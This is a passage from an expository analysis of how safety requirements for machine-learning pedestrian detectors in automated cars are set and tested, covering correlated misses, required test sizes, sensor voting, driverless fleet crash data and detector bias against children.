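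The misses for children are mostly harmless within the ODD because nearly all of them occurred beyond 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels. The system missed 24% of children at that range, but under 1% within 50 metres. However, the 80-metre boundary depends on assumptions about how fast the child and the car are moving. A child running towards the car at 15 km/h, the fastest the ODD allows, reaches the four-second trigger at 94 metres. If a later version of SMIRK drove at 90 km/h, even a child standing still would reach the trigger at 100 metres, and the same network's misses beyond 80 metres would become a serious problem.

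Judging by the matching counts, all 165 of the detector's own misses within 50 metres were pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. People at the edge are often not yet in the car's path, but someone who runs into the road from the side also appears there first.

### Misses in five consecutive images

The limit on sequences is an attempt to state what the car needs, since a single missed image matters much less than several in a row. It is also stricter than the 7% limit. With five images, "more than 20%" means at least two misses. If each image has a probability *p* of a miss, and misses in different images are independent, the probability of two or more is

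$$1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4$$

The second term is the chance of no misses and the third is the chance of exactly one. For *p* = 0.07, the result is

$$1 - 0.696 - 0.262 = 0.042$$

So a detector that missed 7% of pedestrians in every part of the range would exceed the limit in 4.2% of sequences, but the requirement allows only 1%. To stay within 1%, it could miss no more than about 3.3% per image.

This calculation assumes that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next one more likely, which is unrealistic. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image because of her coat, it will probably miss her in the next one too.

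In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image and finds the other 93% in every image. The miss rate per image is still 7%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five images of a sequence is one in 14, compared with about one in 600,000 (0.07<sup>5</sup>) if the misses were independent.

SMIRK's results show that its misses come in runs. With the image check, it missed 1.95% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, 0.37% of the sequences would have contained more than one miss, but 2.3% did, which is six times as many. For the detector alone, independent misses would have given 0.002%, but the actual figure was 0.13%, about 70 times as high.

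SMIRK's design can make this worse. Once the image check has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, even if later images show a pedestrian. The developers chose this rule because only one object appears in each scenario. It helps prevent ghost braking, since SMIRK can't reject a cone and then mistake it for a pedestrian half a second later. But a single wrong rejection can make SMIRK miss a real pedestrian for the rest of the approach instead of a tenth of a second.

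### False positives that should trigger the brakes

A low score on images doesn't always mean worse driving. Borg and colleagues show a picture in which the detector found the pedestrian but drew a box that was much too large, with an IoU of 0.4. A box 100 pixels wide and 125 high around a person who fills 50 by 100 would give the same figure:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{50 \times 100}{100 \times 125} = 0.4$$

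This counts as a false positive because the threshold is 0.5. But there is a person in the box, and SMIRK should brake if that person is on a collision course. In another picture the IoU was only 0.3, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm had made the true box much taller. The developers found that newcomers to the project struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, and they recommend training staff on this.

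The size of the box matters little to SMIRK because the radar measures the distance and the camera mainly has to confirm that the object is a person. In a car that estimated distance from the position of the box, the same error could place the person several metres too near or too far. The right IoU threshold therefore depends on how the rest of the car uses the box. Si, Krini and colleagues, who propose reliability functions for pedestrian detection, complain more generally that the usual quality criteria in computer vision don't account for safety.

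A car can also hit someone its detector found immediately. SMIRK's developers ran 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape, chosen so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. They then repeated the drives with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical setting. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian drives.

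In the two drives that still ended in a collision, the pedestrian was too close from the start. One ran towards the car, which had about a second to react and barely slowed. The other started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 metres per second, and SMIRK cut the speed to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. A better detector would have made no difference in either case. Both drives count as passed because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

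### Where the 93% comes from

SMIRK's developers took most of their numbers from earlier work. They adapted the performance requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). An earlier paper by Jens Henriksson, one of the developers, inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The four-second trigger came from an older braking system that served as a model for SMIRK, but the developers checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

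The 93% comes from an example in the guidance for AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to testing it after installation. For the stage on safety requirements, they show how to make a requirement more precise, using a car that approaches a crossing:

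1. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
2. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. The component must place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position and identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

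Each step makes the requirement easier to test, but 0.93 does not follow from the first two. Hawkins and colleagues say that the examples in their guidance serve only as clarification, so they are not offering the number as a target for others to adopt.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, which has to come from domain experts or regulations before work on the network starts. A developer might base it on the performance of an existing system, safety standards, or the views of experts and users. Engineers then have to translate it into something they can count, because testers generally can't measure risk on the model itself. This is difficult partly because some errors do more harm than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does much less harm than misreading it as 70 mph, but an accuracy score counts each as one error.

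The 93% couldn't have been derived from an accepted accident rate, because SMIRK's requirements don't contain one. The developers rated the severity and controllability of each hazard, but knowing that a hazard "can be fatal" isn't enough to decide whether a miss rate of 7% is low enough or whether it must be 0.7%.

Borg and colleagues borrowed the 93% figure, but they report that they checked it empirically, first in a feasibility study and later in the simulated drives. The drives are weak evidence for it because they used the finished detector, which missed only 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres by itself and 1.95% with the image check. They can show that this detector was good enough in 25 situations, but not that a detector missing 7% of pedestrians, as the 93% figure allows, would have been.

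Hawkins and colleagues describe a better test, in which engineers simulate a system that obeys the stated requirements and see what happens. For SMIRK, the engineers could repeat the drives twice, first deleting 7% of the correct detections at random and then deleting the same number in long consecutive runs. If the car started hitting people only in the second case, they would know that the limit per image was not enough.

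### Working down from an accepted failure rate

Engineers can also start from the failure rate they are willing to accept and calculate the limit. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect No Entry signs and warns the crew when they taxi towards a restricted area. Aviation makes the start easier, because its guidance links the severity of a failure to an accepted frequency. The calculation goes as follows:

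1. A malfunction of the warning counts as minor, so it may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs.
3. A flight encounters two such signs on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000.
4. The taxiing speed, the braking, the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds and a sighting distance of 85 metres leave time for 12 images of each sign.
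5. The system gives a warning if it detects the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if it misses 7 or more.

With independent misses, the limit *p* per image then has to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i} \le 0.0002$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses in 12 images. The largest *p* that works is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one image in ten can be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000, because the system gets 12 chances to detect each sign.

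The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the rule for combining images. It falls to about 8.7% if the system needs 7 detections before it gives a warning, and rises to about 17.7% if it needs only 5. A rule that needs fewer detections also makes false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false warnings for later work and admits that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The assumption that errors in different images are independent is a bigger problem. Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are correlated, but argues that this doesn't invalidate the limits, because engineers use the assumption only to set them and must test the network on real sequences. Pai also claims that a network verified to meet the requirements will meet the original safety target, even if its errors are systematic. This is false if the network is verified only against the limit per image. A network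 that missed 10% of signs in all 12 images, and found the rest every time, would have a miss rate per image of exactly 0.1, but it would fail on 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the accepted rate.

To be fair to Pai, the requirements also include the original limit of 2 in 10,000 for the whole system, and this network would fail a test against it. But then the limit for the whole encounter protects the aircraft. The limit per image is a useful target for the people training the network, but meeting it doesn't show that the system is safe.

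The same problem makes it impossible to judge SMIRK's 7% by itself. Suppose engineers allow SMIRK to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and one detection is enough to start braking. At 70 km/h, the detector gets about 20 images as the car goes from 78 to 39 metres away from the pedestrian, which still leaves room to stop. If misses were independent, SMIRK could miss 71% of the images and still meet the target, since 0.71<sup>20</sup> is about 0.001. If every miss lasted for the whole approach, it could miss only 0.1%. So 7% could be anywhere from ten times stricter than necessary to seventy times too lax, depending on how misses cluster.

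For ghost braking, the missing number is exposure, meaning how often the detector runs. SMIRK runs its detector only when the radar reports something on a collision course. Suppose this happens ten times an hour, for four seconds each time. At ten images a second, the detector would process 400 images an hour, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean one false detection every two and a half hours. If each one caused full braking, no driver would tolerate it. If the radar triggered the detector only once a month, the same rate might be acceptable.

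The precise numbers in research on cars are less firmly derived from safety requirements than they appear. Pai's review of the field finds that Gauerhof and colleagues explain why they chose particular metrics and values, but say little about how those values follow from safety objectives. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) requires the car to correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of *N* images, with a detection rate and position error "sufficient to avoid collisions". This form is more suitable because it refers to whole sequences and to collisions, but the developers of each system must still choose *N* and all the other values.

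To fill in the values for a braking system like SMIRK, engineers would need the stopping distance, the number of dangerous encounters per hour, the share in which the driver fails to brake, and a collision rate that society accepts. They can calculate the stopping distance, and accident records help with some of the rest. Choosing the accepted rate is as much a political decision as a technical one. The task is even harder for Level 3 driving, where the car drives itself until it asks a person to take over. Critics object that nobody has yet broken down vehicle risk at this level into targets for components.

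Step 5 is therefore true in a weaker sense than the argument needs. Engineers can write limits that a detector can pass or fail, but SMIRK's limits don't show how many people a system that just meets them would hit. A limit per encounter would come closer to showing this, though it would also make the available evidence look much smaller. The pedestrian images in SMIRK's independent test come from three figures in 616 scenarios each, so the 158,066 images within 80 metres contain at most 1,848 pedestrian encounters.

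## How much testing does a claimed failure rate need?

Step 6 of the argument is that testers can measure detection performance with enough confidence on representative data. Even if the test data resemble real traffic, which is a separate question, testers still have to decide how many tests a detector must pass before luck becomes an implausible explanation for its results. A few dozen pedestrians can be enough to test a claimed miss rate of 7%, but testers need hundreds of millions of miles to test a claim about the rate at which cars kill people.

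### Tests without a failure

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians, and each test shows it a new pedestrian chosen independently of the others. The chance that it detects all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a detector misses none of its test pedestrians, 42 of them are enough to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below SMIRK's limit of 7%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 pedestrians, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. A limit ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many tests.

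The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a detector that misses exactly 7% of pedestrians, so about one such detector in twenty would pass by luck. A good detector can also fail. One that misses only 1% of pedestrians has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the 42.

### Tests with some misses

Most detectors miss someone in a long test, so testers need a rule that allows for misses. If the detector misses *k* of *n* pedestrians, the exact binomial bound is the value of *p* at which a result this good would have a probability of only 5%:

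$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If a detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound is 10.2%, so the test doesn't show that the true miss rate is below 7%. A detector with a true miss rate of 7% would do at least this well in 29% of such tests. If the detector misses 50 of 1,000, the measured rate is still 5%, but the upper bound falls to 6.3%. This larger test does show that the true rate is below 7%, because a detector with a 7% miss rate would do this well less than 1% of the time.

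To show a miss rate below 7%, a detector may miss at most 2 pedestrians in a test of 100, or 56 in a test of 1,000. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass the smaller test only 12% of the time and the larger one about 83% of the time. Developers with good detectors therefore have their own reason to want a large test.

### Why 50,000 frames can count as 2,000

Both calculations assume independent tests, but neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, and SMIRK's misses came in runs. Let *r* be the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sequence. It is 0 if a miss in one frame reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if the detector always misses both or neither. When testers divide *n* frames into sequences of *m* frames each, the variance of the measured miss rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent frames. The test is then worth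 only as much as a smaller number of independent frames, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

For 50,000 frames in sequences of 50, with *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 25.5 and the effective sample size is about 1,960. If the detector missed nobody, a tester who treated every frame as independent would claim a miss rate below 0.006%. Using the effective sample size, the tester could claim only a rate below 0.15%, a limit 25 times as high.

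Recording more frames of the same scenes hardly helps. At twice the frame rate, the same drives would yield 100,000 frames in sequences of 100, but the effective sample size would rise only from 1,960 to 1,980, even if *r* stayed the same. Recording twice as many sequences would double the effective sample size.

Testers have to estimate *r* from the misses, so they can't estimate it if the test has none. The cautious choice is then to assume *r* = 1 and count sequences. A detector that handled all 1,000 sequences without failing would support a failure rate below 0.3% per sequence.

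Separate sequences can be correlated too. SMIRK's independent test has at most 1,848 encounters, and they involve only three figures. If results for the same figure had a correlation of 0.01, the effective number of encounters would be about 258. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 30. The correlation is probably well above zero for the full system, because the image check rejected the road worker far more often than the other two figures.

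Testers can still verify a limit of 7% if they count encounters and include enough different people. Limits of one in a million are much harder to test, and a car's safety depends on events that are at least that rare.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

For a whole car, testers can count miles instead of pedestrians and deaths instead of misses. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used 1.09 and applied the zero-failure calculation:

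$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for this, with no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even then, the test would show only that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%.

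German motorways are safer than the average American road, so a test there has to be longer. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner (2016) used a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km to calculate a test distance of 6.62 billion km. Ghalan and colleagues repeat this figure as the distance needed to show a reduction at 5% significance. Over 6.62 billion km, cars of average safety would be expected to have ten fatal accidents. They would have four or fewer about 3% of the time, and five or fewer about 7% of the time, so only a result of four or fewer would be significant. Cars that were twice as safe would be expected to have five, and would have four or fewer only 44% of the time, so they would probably fail to prove their advantage even over this distance.

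These calculations assume that fatal accidents are independent, that the test roads match the roads people drive on, and that the risk per mile never changes. Strictly, developers would have to start counting again after every software update that could affect safety.

The same difficulty arose earlier with aircraft software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in 1993. Aviation authorities want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

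In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers start with no preference among possible failure rates and then see *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 is 50%. Testing alone therefore can't support much confidence that a system will run without failure for far longer than it was tested.

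Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3 million hours. A large fleet can drive that many hours, but is unlikely to do so before its first release.

Systems that only assist a driver are even easier to test. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. About 3,000 hours without a failure would establish that rate at 95% confidence. A system without a driver ready to intervene must fail far less often. A developer who builds such a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving needs a substantial fleet and many years, a problem Werling and colleagues call an "approval trap".

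### Three sensors and a vote

The framework is BMW's attempt to avoid this problem. It guided the development of the company's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its four authors, from BMW, two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich, warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism.

One example is a stationary car that blocks part of the lane. The vehicle in front steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to brake. A limit for this situation follows in four steps:

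1. Fleet data indicate that the situation occurs once in 50 hours of driving.
2. If the system doesn't react, a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal.
3. The developers allow this situation to cause one fatal crash in a billion hours.
4. The system may therefore fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million such situations:

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

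Werling and colleagues say that about 2 million successful trials would be needed to show this directly. They use a Bayesian estimate, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is an average over the failure rates that remain plausible after the test. The 95% bound is stricter and would require about 6 million trials. Neither number of trials is feasible on a test track.

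Their solution is to give the car a camera, a radar and a lidar, each with its own software, and to brake when at least two of the three detect the obstacle. A single sensor can then neither prevent braking nor cause it. Suppose the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 obstacles. The estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is

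$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the combined system as a black box would take nearly 100,000 successful trials to reach the same estimate, so the design cuts the testing by a factor of about 100. The estimated failure rate is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane. To meet that limit, each sensor would need about 2,450 trials without a miss, which is feasible on a test track.

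All of this assumes that failures are independent. Consider three sensors that each miss 10% of obstacles in heavy spray and 0.1% otherwise, with spray in 1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses about 0.2% on average. If failures were independent, two or more sensors would miss the same obstacle once in 84,000 encounters, but they actually do so once in about 3,500. Testers could easily overlook the difference, because three quarters of tests with 1,000 encounters would contain no joint failure.

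Werling and colleagues give realistic examples of shared causes. Radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens a sensor's detection range and lengthens the braking distance. They propose training each sensor's network on separate data, measuring performance separately for each situation, and including known shared causes in the calculation. This works only for causes someone has thought of. For the rest, they admit it is hard to estimate how strongly failures depend on each other when failures are so rare.

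Butler and Finelli had raised this objection against aircraft that run several independently written programs and let them vote. To prove that the programs almost never fail together, engineers would need roughly as much testing as they would to test the combined system directly. Different physical sensors give a better reason to expect independent failures than different programming teams do, but that is still weaker evidence than measuring how often the sensors fail together.

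### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers may also need fewer tests if they already have reason to trust the detector. In Bayesian inference, they start with a prior, which is their judgement of how probable each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results. Few people could defend a complete prior for a neural network, so Strigini and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference. With this method, engineers make only one or two statements about the failure rate and then assume the least favourable prior that fits them.

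Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a higher value *p*. In the worst case, a good detector misses exactly ε and a bad one misses only slightly more than *p*. After *n* tests without a miss, the assessor's confidence is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.01% needs 830 tests to become 95% sure that it is at most 0.1%, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 3,270 tests, which is more than the rule requires.

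Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this approach to road testing in 2019. For Kalra and Paddock's target, an assessor who was already 90% sure that a car was ten times safer than human drivers would need about 76 million miles of driving instead of 275 million.

The reduction in testing is justified only if the initial 90% is. For hand-written software, that figure could come partly from code reviews and design analyses. A detector's opacity rules out most of these methods, so someone who wants to replace verification with measurement can't easily use a prior that depends on them.

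### Looking for failures where they are likely

Random driving wastes most of its miles on situations that no detector would get wrong. Testers can instead choose dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. In importance sampling, each failure gets a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *F* is 1 if the system fails in situation *x* and 0 if it doesn't, *f* is how often the situation occurs in traffic, and *q* is how often the testers chose it. If one encounter in 1,000 takes place in dense fog and the detector fails in 1% of those, random testing would need about a million encounters to find ten fog failures. Testing only in fog would need 1,000. Each failure would then count as a thousandth of a failure, which gives the correct rate of one fog failure per 100,000 encounters in traffic.

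But the same test would miss any failures in clear weather, because testers didn't look for them there. Testers also need to know how common fog is. If their estimate is off by a factor of ten, their result will be too, however many tests they run.

BMW's method combines targeted tests with simulation. Engineers first use track experiments to find which conditions affect each sensor. Werling and colleagues use artificial data to show why the design of these experiments matters. Changing one condition at a time over 100 runs did not reveal that the angle of the blocking car affected detection. Testing all 16 combinations of four conditions over 96 runs did reveal it, because the effect of the angle depended on the speed.

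The engineers then repeat a rare situation on a track, perhaps 1,000 times, and build a statistical model of the sensors' errors. A computer draws random cases from this model and calculates whether the car stops in time. For the blocked lane, 100,000 simulated cases gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus 1.1. If this situation occurs once every 50 hours, that means about 1.1 severe injuries or deaths per million hours. In the example, human drivers cause 0.15 per million hours across all situations, so the design was far too dangerous. Its developers fixed the problem by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

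The "plus or minus 1.1" covers only the randomness of the simulation. The developers could shrink it by a factor of ten with 10 million simulated cases, but the model of the sensors would still come from 1,000 runs on a track. If an important cause of failure never occurred in those runs, it would be absent from the simulated cases too.

Simulation results are more convincing when they show that a system is unsafe than when they show that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if the simulator overstated the crash rate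 tenfold, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver and would not be ready for public roads.

### No target for the component

The BMW framework also gives a reason to doubt step 5, which assumes that engineers can set a limit for the detector and test against it. Werling and colleagues object that, for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the accepted risk of the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components but doesn't clearly explain how. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI in cars, then assumes that someone has already done this. In their view nobody has, so a developer who follows both documents can end up testing a network against an unjustified target.

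The framework mostly avoids using a claimed failure rate. Suppose a sensor must detect an obstacle at 50 metres but detects it at 45. A pass-or-fail test would count this as a complete miss, although the car might still stop in time or hit the obstacle at a much lower speed. The framework therefore records the detection distance and uses simulation to calculate the consequences. Measured performance is one input to a calculation of injuries per hour, and only the final result has to meet a limit.

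This is a better use of measurement than comparing a miss rate with a borrowed 7% figure. But it requires far more knowledge of the system than black-box testing does. Engineers have to understand how the sensors, the voting and the brakes interact, which is why Werling and colleagues call the approach "gray-box." They report that BMW's system is performing as expected on the road, but they publish no figures that would let outsiders check.

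### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis in the United States have now driven distances that seemed impractical when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the largest operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the distance they calculated that a fleet with no deaths would need to drive.

Interpreting crash counts requires knowing the miles driven. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but that the company had also put more cars on the road. Operators must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, but no national rule requires them to report miles. Researchers can therefore calculate crash rates for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, but not for most of its competitors.

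The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways for both groups. Driverless operators have to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

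| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car hit from behind by one other vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |

The first two intervals lie well below 1, so by this measure Waymo's cars had fewer crashes and fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The other three include 1. Waymo's cars could have had a third as many crashes with cyclists as human drivers did, or more than three times as many.

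Waymo supplied the mileage itself, but would have had to overstate it about threefold to produce the overall difference. Differences in where the cars drive are harder to dismiss. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and there were no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for this.

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crashes, a rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. They would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate at 95% confidence.

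Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance and also exclude motorways from the human benchmark. They show 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about 3 of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The upper end of a 95% interval around 3 is only about 9, so chance can't explain the difference. The extra miles also make the result for cyclists clearer, with 9 injury crashes compared with an expected 65. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms it, which could make its number somewhat too low. But it doesn't correct the human figure for unreported serious crashes.

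The results for single cities are more uneven. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and a driver of average safety would have had none 15% of the time by chance.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether Waymo cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened after June 2026. If the other two were the only ones before then, Waymo had two fatal crashes where the human rate from the insurance institute's study would predict six. At that rate, human drivers would have two or fewer about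 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The comparison is rough, because the predicted six is based on earlier years and a different mix of cities.

Injury figures also depend on how many people are in the car. About half of the Waymo cars in the insurance institute's 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, allowed for this using a field about passengers' seat belts in the federal reports. Of 167 driverless crashes from several companies, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

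Another problem is that operators write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. The driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, according to those records, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events. Human readers might make the same mistake to some degree, which would matter most for claims about who caused a crash.

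Insurance claims avoid some of these difficulties because they don't depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

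Several methods thus indicate that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets where they operate, although all of them rely on Waymo for the mileage. None gives a miss rate for a pedestrian detector, since a crash depends on the whole car and everyone around it. Carmakers also can't use such results to justify a first release, because a fleet collects these miles only after its cars are driving among the public.

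## When does a good measured score fail to show safety?

Step 6 of the argument requires representative test data as well as enough of them, and it assumes that a detector with a better score does less harm. A large sample guarantees neither. To see where the problems arise, divide all encounters with pedestrians into groups, such as children at dusk 30 metres ahead. The harm a car does by missing people is then

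$$\text{harm} = \sum_g w_g\, m_g\, h_g$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is how often group *g* occurs in traffic, *m<sub>g</sub>* is the detector's miss rate for that group, and *h<sub>g</sub>* is the average harm from one miss. An overall miss rate uses the group's share of the test set instead of its share of traffic, and it counts every miss as equally harmful. The measured *m<sub>g</sub>* can also be wrong because of bad labels, or out of date because of a software update.

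### Roads unlike the test images

Developers usually take their test images from the same collection as their training images. Keser points out that such a test may not reflect performance on the road, where cars meet situations that neither set contains. Machine-learning engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. Houben and colleagues name changing weather and different camera setups as causes. They give a carnival and a cycling event as examples of scenes that might be unlike anything in the training data.

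*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It was 99% reliable in 100 ordinary drives with clear visibility, but it broke the requirement 31 times in another 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

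The overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of drives. If hard conditions made up 1% of driving, about 1.3% of drives would fail. At 10%, 4% would fail, and at 50%, 16% would. Testers could honestly report any of these numbers for the same detector. Yang and Wang designed the hard drives to probe known weaknesses, so even the 31% is not a failure rate for bad weather.

Testers can reweight the results to match real traffic, as in importance sampling, but they can't do this for a condition that is missing from the test. The usual remedy is scenario coverage, which means listing the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) and testing each one. This works for well-known conditions such as fog and glare, but not for a condition that nobody listed.

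A new camera position is a less obvious form of shift, because it changes every image at once. On a flat road, a person's feet appear below the horizon by

$$y = \frac{f\,c}{d}$$

pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *c* is the height of the camera and *d* is the distance. Take *f* = 1,000 and a pedestrian 20 metres away. A camera 2.4 metres up in a truck shows the feet 120 pixels below the horizon, while a camera 1.4 metres up in a car shows them 70 pixels below. If a network had learned to judge distance from this cue in trucks, it would place the pedestrian 34 metres from the car. A real network probably uses other cues too, so the error might be smaller. But a supplier that sells one detector for several vehicles can't assume that a test in one of them applies to the rest.

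### Children and the average pedestrian

As with SMIRK's road worker, an average score can hide a group that the detector handles badly, even if the test set has exactly the right mix of pedestrians. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit, found that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight detectors on four datasets. Children had a significantly higher miss rate than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the average gap was 20.14 percentage points.

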